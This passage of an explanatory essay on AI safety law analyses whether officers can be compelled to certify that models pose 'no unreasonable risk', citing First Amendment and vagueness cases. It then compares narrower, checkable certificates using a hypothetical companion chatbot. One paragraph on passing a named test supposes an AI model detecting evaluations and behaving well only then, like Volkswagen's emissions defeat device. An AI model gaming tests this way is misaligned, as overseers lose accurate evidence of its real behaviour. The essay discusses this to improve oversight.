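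In the glyphosate case, the dissenting judge, Mary Schroeder, and some groups that filed briefs worried that companies could manufacture a controversy to avoid a required warning. The majority saw no sign of that with glyphosate. The worry is more serious with AI because developers employ many of the experts whose opinions would show whether a real dispute exists.

### Reports that require an opinion

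In 2024 the court considered two California laws that required reports to the government instead of warnings to customers. The first, the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, covered online services that children were likely to use. Before launching such a service, a business had to write a report on whether the service could harm children, for example by exposing them to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and plan how to reduce the risks. The state's attorney general could demand the report but had to keep it confidential.

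California argued that the law did not make businesses express any message. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), because a business can't assess the risk of harmful content without deciding what is harmful. For example, if a student researches eating disorders for a school project and the service then shows her more on the subject, the business completing the report has to form an opinion on whether that material would hurt her. The First Amendment applied even though the reports were confidential, since the Supreme Court has applied it to disclosures that only the government sees. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and kept the requirement blocked, but it told the trial judge to reconsider most of the rest of the law.

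Less than three weeks later, the same three judges decided *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a case brought by the social media company X. California required large platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation, and what they did about such posts. A trial judge had found these reports purely factual because a platform only had to describe its existing policies and didn't have to adopt any of the categories. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and reversed that decision. The court said that the reports compelled each company to reveal "its policy opinion about contentious issues" (quoted in Goldman, 2024, *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Much of California’s Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law (AB 587)*). The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) quotes a further objection, that platforms had to recast their practices "in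 language prescribed by the State".

The court did not decide whether California could make platforms disclose their terms of service and how they enforce them, without reference to those categories. Goldman, a law professor, thinks a related duty to post those terms also has serious constitutional defects. Both 2024 rulings were preliminary, so the judges were predicting which side would win.

### Challenges to AI disclosure laws

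The closest AI case so far concerns training data. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of the data they used. The developer xAI sued, arguing that the law compels speech, takes trade secrets without compensation and is too vague. In March, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026), but saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law*, 2026).

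xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard the case on November 18. It had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, supports California on the speech claim. Knight Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built* explains its view that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products. If the court adopts that view, a list of safety tests should be fairly secure too.

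Stempel (2026), in *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech*, reports that John Cronan, a federal judge in New York, dismissed X's challenge to a law requiring reports on contested subjects, much like the one the Ninth Circuit had blocked. Cronan described the required information as "purely factual and uncontroversial". New York is outside the Ninth Circuit, so he did not have to follow its ruling. Developers who bring nearly identical challenges in San Francisco and Manhattan might therefore get different rulings.

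Disclosure rules have had less success with political advertising. In September 2026 a judge found that Montana's law requiring disclaimers on negative political ads with AI-generated content was probably unconstitutional, according to MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026). Courts give political speech the strongest protection, so the ruling is weak evidence of how they would treat a required safety certificate.

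A pending case is closer to the disputes about emotional dependence on chatbots. *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’* (Bilyk, 2026) describes an October lawsuit against California's requirement that social media platforms carry a mental health warning. *The Right Not to Speak* (Calvert, 2026) argues that such warnings are subjective and probably unconstitutional. If the courts agree, a state would also struggle to make companies warn that chatbots cause dependence.

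### The case against the certificate and the case for it

A developer challenging a certificate of "no unreasonable risk" would first point out that "unreasonable" is a value judgment, so the statement is not purely factual. Experts also dispute the facts behind it. In *Wheat Growers*, the court held that a genuine scientific controversy was enough to disqualify a Proposition 65 warning from lenient review.

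The developer would then argue for strict scrutiny. The Ninth Circuit decides whether speech is commercial by asking whether it is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. A certificate refers to a product, but it isn't an advertisement, and a company would file it only because the law required it. The assessment of possible harms in SB 1047 also closely resembles the report on harm to children in *NetChoice*.

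The state could answer that the certificate is incidental to a rule about conduct. A state may forbid companies to release dangerous products, and it needs some way to learn whether they have complied. Taxpayers sign returns and carmakers certify that their brakes meet federal standards. If every signed conclusion about compliance needed strict scrutiny, many ordinary laws would be in trouble, so other judges have a reason to read the Ninth Circuit's rulings narrowly. Those rulings also concerned what people say and see online, which the First Amendment protects in its own right. It does not protect a cyberattack on a power station. (A developer could reply that a model's answers are a form of speech, too.)

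The glyphosate case also differs in that sellers had to disparage their own product, whereas the certificate would make a company say that its product is safe enough, which most companies are happy to say. This difference helps the state a little, but an officer who thinks the question has no answer yet would still have to take a side.

Even under a stricter test, the state would have some good arguments. Preventing mass casualties is clearly a compelling interest. The state also can't publish the information itself, as California could with glyphosate, because only the developer has its unpublished test results. The state would have more trouble showing that the requirement is narrowly tailored, because a developer could point out that the state could demand the test records or send in its own evaluators, and neither would require the company to express an opinion. On the existing precedents,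 a developer in California would probably defeat the bare declaration, but would have a much weaker case against a duty to hand over test records.

The outcome depends partly on what the company has to say and partly on who reads it:

| | Confidential filing | Published statement |
|---|---|---|
| **Opinion: "The model poses no unreasonable risk"** | Open to challenge under *NetChoice*, though it can't mislead the public | Most open to challenge, because readers may take a disputed opinion as fact |
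| **Record: "We ran these tests and got these results"** | Easiest to defend | Fairly easy to defend, but the company may claim trade secrets |

A confidential filing can't be justified as helping customers choose, which is one of the usual justifications for disclosure, so the state would have to rely on its need to enforce the law. If the state chooses the headings for a record of tests, a company can also raise the objection that X made. For example, a company that considers loss of control imaginary might object to reporting its tests under that heading. A statement that it ran no such test would be factual, but the Ninth Circuit was not persuaded by a similar argument about platforms that had no definition of hate speech.

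### Vagueness and fair notice

A vagueness challenge rests on the Constitution's guarantee of due process. A penal law must tell ordinary people what it forbids and give prosecutors and juries enough guidance to prevent arbitrary enforcement. Ng's fear that a jury might condemn a developer's safeguards years later is essentially a complaint about vagueness.

In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court upheld a local law that required shops to get a license to sell items marketed for use with illegal drugs. It explained that courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulations and civil penalties than in criminal laws, and are strictest when a law threatens free speech. It added that a scienter requirement can reduce a law's vagueness, especially the lack of notice. Requiring a certificate under penalty of perjury regulates business, creates a basis for criminal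 charges and compels speech, so each side could cite part of the Court's reasoning.

*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is probably a developer's best precedent for challenging a certification requirement. A federal law lengthened the sentences of people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, which it defined to include any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to ignore what the defendant had done, imagine an ordinary instance of the crime and decide whether it was risky enough. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the law because the results were too unpredictable. An officer certifying a new model would similarly have to imagine its typical users, its worst users and what they might do with it.

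But the Court also said in *Johnson* that it did not doubt the constitutionality of laws that apply a standard such as "substantial risk" to real conduct. Many criminal codes punish people who consciously ignore a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and juries apply those laws to drivers and gun owners. The state would argue that releasing a particular model after seeing its test results is real conduct too. It could add that companies have operated under "unreasonable risk" standards in negligence and chemicals law for decades. In those fields, however, a person who signs a form does not usually commit perjury by misjudging the risk.

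A knowledge requirement helps the state most against a vagueness challenge when the officer lied. If she told colleagues that the model was dangerous by any standard and then swore that it wasn't, she would have a weak claim that the law gave her no warning. Courts usually reject vagueness claims from people whose own conduct the law clearly covers. An officer who sincerely applied one sensible reading of the standard is also fairly safe. But a knowledge requirement does not define "unreasonable" or stop a prosecutor from choosing which of several doubtful certificates to investigate. It also cannot help the state defend a rule like SB 1047's flat prohibition, which did not depend on knowledge.

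Making the requirement less vague can make the speech problem worse. If a legislature spells out every harm the officer must consider, she knows better what the law requires, but the company has to speak more in the state's terms, which was the objection in *X Corp*. A numerical limit and a named test would ease both problems. Proposition 65 has such a limit. It exempts an exposure if a business can show that no more than one person in 100,000 would be expected to get cancer from it over a lifetime.

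### What the courts have left open

No court has ruled on a requirement to certify that an AI model poses no unreasonable risk, because no such requirement has taken effect. The vagueness claim in *NetChoice* was still undecided when the case reached the Ninth Circuit. In *Wheat Growers*, the Ninth Circuit declined to say whether a government with strong enough reasons can ever compel a statement that is accurate but controversial. That question matters most for AI, where the state could argue that it was trying to prevent thousands of deaths. The Supreme Court has not decided whether an expert dispute alone makes a safety disclosure controversial, so it could side with either the Ninth Circuit or Judge Schroeder.

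European courts generally ask whether a burden on speech or business is proportionate to its purpose, and they have no equivalent of the American "purely factual and uncontroversial" test. California modeled its children's law on a British code that expects online services to assess risks to children. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires platforms to give opinions about harm in their systemic risk assessments. An AI company could therefore have to give European regulators an opinion that California could not compel.

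## Narrower certificates that could be checked

Instead of asking an officer to certify that a model poses no unreasonable risk, a legislature could ask for a narrower statement. There are at least six options, and each offers less protection but is easier to check. They are easiest to compare when applied to a single product whose harm is disputed.

Suppose a company wants to release Robin, a companion chatbot for lonely adults. Some psychologists suspect that products like this make people emotionally dependent. Others think they mostly comfort people who were isolated already, and the two camps don't agree on how to measure dependence. The company has had 1,000 volunteers use Robin for six months and then fill in a 20-point questionnaire. Forty of them, or 4 percent, scored above 12, which the questionnaire's designers call high. (The catastrophic-risk laws described earlier don't cover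 this kind of harm, so the example only illustrates how the certificates would work.)

| Certificate | What the officer would sign | What an inspector could examine |
|---|---|---|
| **Framework followed** | "We ran the trial and the monthly reviews that our published framework requires." | Trial records, minutes, the release date |
| **Test passed** | "No more than 5 percent of volunteers had high scores on the named questionnaire." | The raw answers, or a repeat of the test |
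| **Reasons given** | "We conclude that Robin is fit for release. We assume that our customers resemble the volunteers. One of our three psychologists disagrees, and her letter is attached." | Whether the files match this account and the assumption holds |
| **Forecast** | "There is a 90 percent chance that between 3 and 6 percent of customers will have high scores after six months." | A survey of customers six months later |
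| **Public finding** | "Our application contains every result we have on dependence." (An agency decides whether the risk is acceptable.) | The company's files and the agency's published reasons |
| **Duty to update** | "We will survey customers every quarter, report serious harm within 15 days and correct our statements if high scores pass 5 percent." | Survey dates, complaint logs, the timing of reports |

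### Following a published framework

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline from 2025, would make large developers certify that they had followed their own frameworks. Each company would explain how it assesses and mitigates "unreasonable" catastrophic risks, name an officer responsible for the framework, and confirm before each release that it had put the framework into practice. The proposal uses "unreasonable" only to describe the risks a company's framework must address, so nobody would have to declare that no such risk remains.

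The proposal would prohibit intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance, and let the attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations. A company would first have 30 days to correct a violation. This grace period works better for a missing document than for a skipped test. If Robin's maker skipped a promised trial, running it a month after release would do little for customers who had already become attached.

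The bigger weakness is that a company can follow a bad framework perfectly. Robin's maker could promise a monthly meeting about dependence and nothing else, and its officer could truthfully certify that all 12 meetings took place. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, makes this objection to California's SB 53. It argues that a company could say, in effect, "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks", and drop an inconvenient promise by publishing a new version of its framework.

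One reply is that publishing a framework exposes the company to criticism, and a framework that promises only meetings would look bad beside a competitor's if customers or journalists read them. A stronger reply is to set minimum requirements. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act, a regulator would have 180 days after the law passed to write them and would have to review them every year. A company that materially changed its framework would have 30 days to publish a justification. But a regulator can only write useful requirements if it knows roughly what works, and it may not know that for emotional dependence.

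### What happened when regulators required plans

Governments have tried requiring companies in other industries to write and follow their own safety plans. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) compared this approach with two more familiar ones, prescribing equipment and setting a required result. They argued that planning rules make most sense when the government can't easily measure the result and companies differ too much, or change too quickly, for one technical fix to suit them all.

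AI developers fit that description well. But the argument assumes that the government knows roughly what it wants, even if it can't measure it. Regulators knew they wanted less *Salmonella* in meat, but a regulator who isn't sure whether a widower's nightly chats with Robin harm or comfort him can't say what a good plan would achieve.

The 1996 meat rules required each plant to identify the points in its process where it could control contamination, set a limit for each one, and keep records. Over the next few years, *Salmonella* fell by about 10 to 60 percent, depending on the product. Yet when officials examined 47 plants in depth, they found significant violations in 44, and 42 of those had incomplete analyses of their own hazards. The before-and-after figures can't show how much of the fall in *Salmonella* was due to the rules, and the 47 plants were less than 1 percent of the total.

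Government inspectors were always present in these plants, but they could only judge whether a plant was following its plan. Few people could judge whether the plan was any good, and two of the largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans. Inspectors visited fish processors once a year. About half the time, the product line they had chosen wasn't running, so they just read the paperwork. An auditor who checks only whether an AI company followed its framework would be in much the same position.

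Coglianese and Lazer also noticed that a company gains little by listing a hazard that inspectors would never find themselves, especially if it would be expensive to fix. But the reason for letting companies write the plans is that they know about such hazards.

Later research on pollution is more encouraging. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, compared about 31,000 factories in states with and without planning rules for toxic chemicals, which 14 American states adopted in the 1990s. Factories under the rules cut their toxic releases by more and were more likely to reduce pollution at its source. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, which examined state pollution-prevention programs and a 1990 federal law, also found strong evidence that such policies can affect releases. These studies are better evidence than the meat figures because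 they could compare places with and without the rules, or with different start dates. But factories report their own releases, so some of the improvement could reflect changes in reporting rather than in pollution.

These results probably overstate how well AI frameworks would work. A factory that studies how it uses solvent may find that it can waste less and save money, so planning alone can change what it does. Robin's maker would have the opposite incentive, because its most attached customers may also be its most profitable. The researchers could also count pounds of chemicals, but anyone running a comparable study of chatbot frameworks would first have to choose a measure of dependence.

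Companies can also produce plans that nobody has thought about. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, members of Congress pointed out that BP's spill response plan for the Gulf of Mexico discussed protecting walruses, which don't live there. It also listed a scientist who had died in 2005 as a contact. Three other oil companies' plans also mentioned walruses, and federal regulators had approved the plans. An officer could have certified that each plan existed and covered the required headings.

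On this evidence, a certificate that a company followed its framework is worth having, but mainly if someone competent reads the framework as well.

### Passing a named test

A certificate that Robin scored below a stated limit is the easiest to verify, because an inspector can repeat the test. Levy and Perl propose similar certificates for failure rates. But the public loses protection from any harm the test doesn't measure. Robin could pass a questionnaire on dependence while encouraging some customers to stop taking their medication.

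A company can also design its product to pass a fixed test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an official emissions test and run their full pollution controls only then. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested could behave similarly, even if nobody programmed it to.

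A company can also defeat a test without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose Robin's engineers build 20 versions, and in every one of them the true rate of high scores is 6 percent, just over the 5 percent limit. They try each version on a new group of 1,000 volunteers. By luck alone, a given version has about a 10 percent chance of producing 50 or fewer high scores and passing. The chance that at least one of the 20 passes is

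1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 0.88

The officer could then truthfully certify the version that passed, although it is no better than the other 19.

An inspector can catch this by asking how many versions the company tried, so the certificate should include the number. Better still, the inspector could retest the chosen version on new volunteers, and it would probably fail. When testing a model's answers, the inspector could keep the questions secret and replace them regularly, although outside experts can't criticize questions they haven't seen. New questions also don't help if the company has trained Robin to avoid phrases associated with dependence while customers become just as attached as before. To notice that, the inspector would need to measure something else, such as how many hours people spend with Robin or whether they see their friends less.

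Fixed numbers can also go out of date even if no one games them. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives the example of SB 1047's computing threshold, which determined which models the bill covered. The same month the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many larger ones at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer to regulate a large developer's procedures and activities as a whole, partly because the dangerous properties of models are still "murky and contested". Their approach avoids relying on an outdated threshold but brings back the problem of weak procedures.

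### Giving the conclusion with its reasons

With this kind of certificate, the officer may conclude that Robin is fit for release, but she has to give the evidence and reasoning behind that conclusion. The final version of SB 1047 came fairly close to asking for this, and engineers who write safety cases do it at greater length.

An inspector can check more than whether the attached letter is genuine. The certificate assumes that customers resemble the volunteers. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 volunteers lived alone, and 20 of them had high scores, compared with 20 of the 800 who lived with other people. The rates are 10 percent and 2.5 percent. If the company's sales records show that 60 percent of its customers live alone, the expected rate among customers is

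(0.6 × 10%) + (0.4 × 2.5%) = 7%

The trial's 4 percent figure was accurate but a poor predictor of what would happen after release. If the officer had signed only the conclusion, the inspector wouldn't have known which assumption to test.

This certificate sets no limit on danger. The officer could write that Robin will probably make one customer in ten dependent, explain why she thinks the comfort it gives is worth that, and release the model. Regulators and customers would at least know about the risk, but some customers would still be harmed.

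A nervous company might also hide its real doubts among 40 trivial ones. To prevent this, a legislature could require the officer to name the assumption that would most change her conclusion if it were wrong, and the evidence that would persuade her to withdraw the product. Robin should name the assumption about customers. If an officer named a minor assumption instead and the important one later proved false, she would have to explain her choice.

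Companies object that disclosure exposes their secrets. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, warned that an early draft of the FRONTIER Act could put entrepreneurs' trade secrets at risk. Anthropic's 2025 proposal would let a company redact secrets if it briefly identified and justified each redaction. A regulator or auditor would still need to see the unredacted version.

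### Forecasts that someone can score

METR has already suggested that Anthropic predict which tasks its models can't do. A law could similarly require numerical forecasts. Robin's officer would forecast how many customers will have high scores, and an independent survey would measure how many do.

An officer could try to be safe by forecasting "between 0 and 50 percent". Statisticians have scoring rules that discourage this. A standard rule for 90 percent ranges adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the result fell outside it, and lower scores are better:

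| Forecast | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 percent | 5 percent | 3 |
| 3 to 6 percent | 7 percent | 3 + (20 × 1) = 23 |
| 0 to 50 percent | 5 percent | 50 |

Regulators can learn much more from an officer's record than from one result. If she gives 20 separate forecasts with 90 percent ranges, about 18 of the results should fall inside them. If only 12 do, she is almost certainly overconfident, since a well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly in about one of every 2,400 sets of 20 forecasts. Regulators could then give her next certificate less weight without having to decide whether she was lying.

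Forecasts also separate the estimate from the value judgment. Two psychologists who disagree about whether a high score is harmful can still agree on whether 5 percent of customers had one. But forecasts offer less protection than a certificate of no unreasonable risk, because an accurate forecast doesn't make a product safe. An officer could correctly predict that 20 percent of customers will become dependent, be rated highly for accuracy and keep selling the product.

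This approach fails for catastrophes. Suppose one expert puts the chance that a model causes a mass-casualty attack at one in a thousand per year, and another puts it at one in a million. Both give at least a 99.9 percent chance of a year without an attack, so such a year is barely evidence for either estimate. It would take about 3,000 years without an attack to favor the second expert by 20 to 1, or 300 years if ten companies had similar models with independent risks. An attack would favor the first expert by 1,000 to 1, but it would come too late to help certify that model.

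Companies can instead forecast things that happen more often, such as how many attempts to bypass a model's safeguards will succeed in the next three months, or whether the next model will be able to do a particular laboratory planning task. Checking those forecasts would show whether an officer understands her own product. But an officer with an excellent forecasting record could still be wrong by a factor of a thousand about how likely a successful bypass is to lead to an attack, which is where experts on catastrophic risk disagree most.

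### Leaving the finding to a public body

A legislature could require the officer to certify only that the company's application is complete, and have an agency decide whether the risk is acceptable. The officer's statement would then be easy to check by searching the company's files for results missing from the application.

*Certified Safe* (2024) sets out a detailed scheme of this kind, based on the way American regulators approve aircraft designs:

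1. Before training a large model, the developer estimates what it will be able to do, agrees on security measures and gets permission to start.
2. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments, and the regulator checks the results against the list.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a document stating the conditions for its use and the safety measures that must continue.

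The report acknowledges several things that could go wrong. A developer might use the model internally without permission. The regulator might fail to write a complete list of requirements or find reliable experiments to match them. A threshold based on computing power might catch harmless models, and the paperwork might slow American companies down. The problems with the list and the experiments are the same ones that make "no unreasonable risk" hard to certify, so moving them from the officer to the agency doesn't solve them.

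A public body has the authority to settle a question for legal purposes while experts continue to argue. It could declare that a high score in more than 5 percent of users is unacceptable, hold hearings, publish its reasons and change the number later. The FRONTIER Act text also provides for expert panels on particular catastrophic risks, though they would advise on which assessors to license. A legislature can also avoid measuring the harm. A 2025 California law requires operators of companion chatbots to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. An inspector can check that the reminders appear without knowing whether they reduce dependence.

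Proposals in Washington differ in how much the government would have to prove before acting. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that a bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. Stan reports that Amy Klobuchar, in the Senate talks on a duty of care, insisted that any agreement require developers to work with government experts to verify and test their models.

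Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October 2026. The draft would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, explains that the Commerce Department would first have to persuade a federal court. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators, who could certify themselves. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft doesn't mention the harm of failing to block it. Anthropic has said it will revise the draft's wording on state laws, and suggested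 that later proposals would address some other complaints.

When experts disagree, these rules matter more than the definition of the harm. The approval scheme in *Certified Safe* makes a developer wait until it can demonstrate safety. Anthropic's draft lets a model go ahead unless the government can demonstrate imminent danger. On the same evidence, Robin would stay off the market under the first rule and go on sale under the second.

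Government approval could also give Robin's maker less reason to look for problems and a ready defense if a customer sues. That is a reason to combine approval with a duty to keep looking for problems afterward.

### Reporting harm and correcting the statement

A certificate signed at release describes only what the company knew that day, so an officer could also promise to report serious incidents and to correct her statement if the evidence changes. California, New York and Illinois already require large developers to report critical safety incidents. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a federal bill from June 2026 that would also require developers to report dangerous capabilities, even if no accident has occurred.

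An investigator can check this promise by finding out what the company knew and when. Chemicals law shows how that works while the science is unsettled. American companies must promptly tell the EPA about any information suggesting that a chemical poses a substantial risk. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including a 1981 blood test indicating that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. The case was about what DuPont had known and not reported, so the EPA didn't first have to establish how harmful PFOA was.

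A company can't report evidence it hasn't noticed, and a duty to report can give it a reason not to look, so Robin's officer promises a survey every quarter. An inspector can tell if the company skips one. The promise also has to define what counts as a change in the evidence, because "we will correct this statement if new information warrants it" lets the company decide. Such definitions can be hard to write. The FRONTIER Act, for example, counts any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident but doesn't define loss of control, and its test for deception is as hard to apply as the one in Illinois's law. Robin's 5 percent limit is cruder, but two inspectors would agree on whether the company had exceeded it.

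This approach doesn't help the first people harmed. That may be tolerable for emotional dependence, which develops over months and which some people recover from, as long as the company changes or withdraws the product when the survey results are bad. A promise to correct a statement doesn't by itself require the company to do either. The approach is no use as the only protection against a pandemic. And a company that has published a model for anyone to download can't take it back, even if it corrects its statement.

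### The case for keeping a broad duty

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company, an American drug maker, began selling a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat. *Certified Safe* recounts that the company's laboratory had checked the liquid's flavor, appearance and fragrance, but nobody had tested whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, which is used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. An officer could truthfully have certified that the medicine had passed every test the company used, and the law at the time required no others.

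Narrow certificates have this weakness because they cover only the harms someone thought to list, and a company that has satisfied the list can say it has done its job. Under a broad duty of care, a court could ask why nobody had tested the medicine on an animal first. If Robin passed its dependence test but persuaded some customers to stop taking their medication, the same duty would let a court ask whether a careful company would have noticed.

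ARI wants a federal law to go further than SB 53 for this reason. The earlier version of New York's RAISE Act required reasonable safeguards and included a prohibition that has since been removed. ARI praised that version because it gave the public some recourse against a company that published a weak framework and followed it.

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, give a more general argument for starting with broad principles. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better when a regulator doesn't yet know what behavior to require, but they cost more to enforce and leave companies less certain of what is expected. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mostly with principles, closely supervise how developers apply them, build their own expertise, and move toward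 rules as knowledge improves.

Their recommendation depends on several stated assumptions, including that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules, and that frontier developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty. The first is harder to accept when the experts a regulator would consult disagree with each other. The meat inspectors struggled to judge plans even though everyone agreed that *Salmonella* was bad. The second is plausible for a company with billions of dollars in revenue and a large legal department, but less so for a small company that makes a companion chatbot.

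A law can impose a broad duty of care on the company without making the officer swear that she has met it. It can require her to sign only for the tests, reasons and reports that an inspector can check. If Robin harms people, a court can then use those records to decide whether the company was careful, much as courts already do in negligence cases. A jury might still judge past safeguards by current opinions, as Ng worries, but it would have a dated account of what the company knew, what it assumed and who disagreed, which an honest officer would probably welcome.
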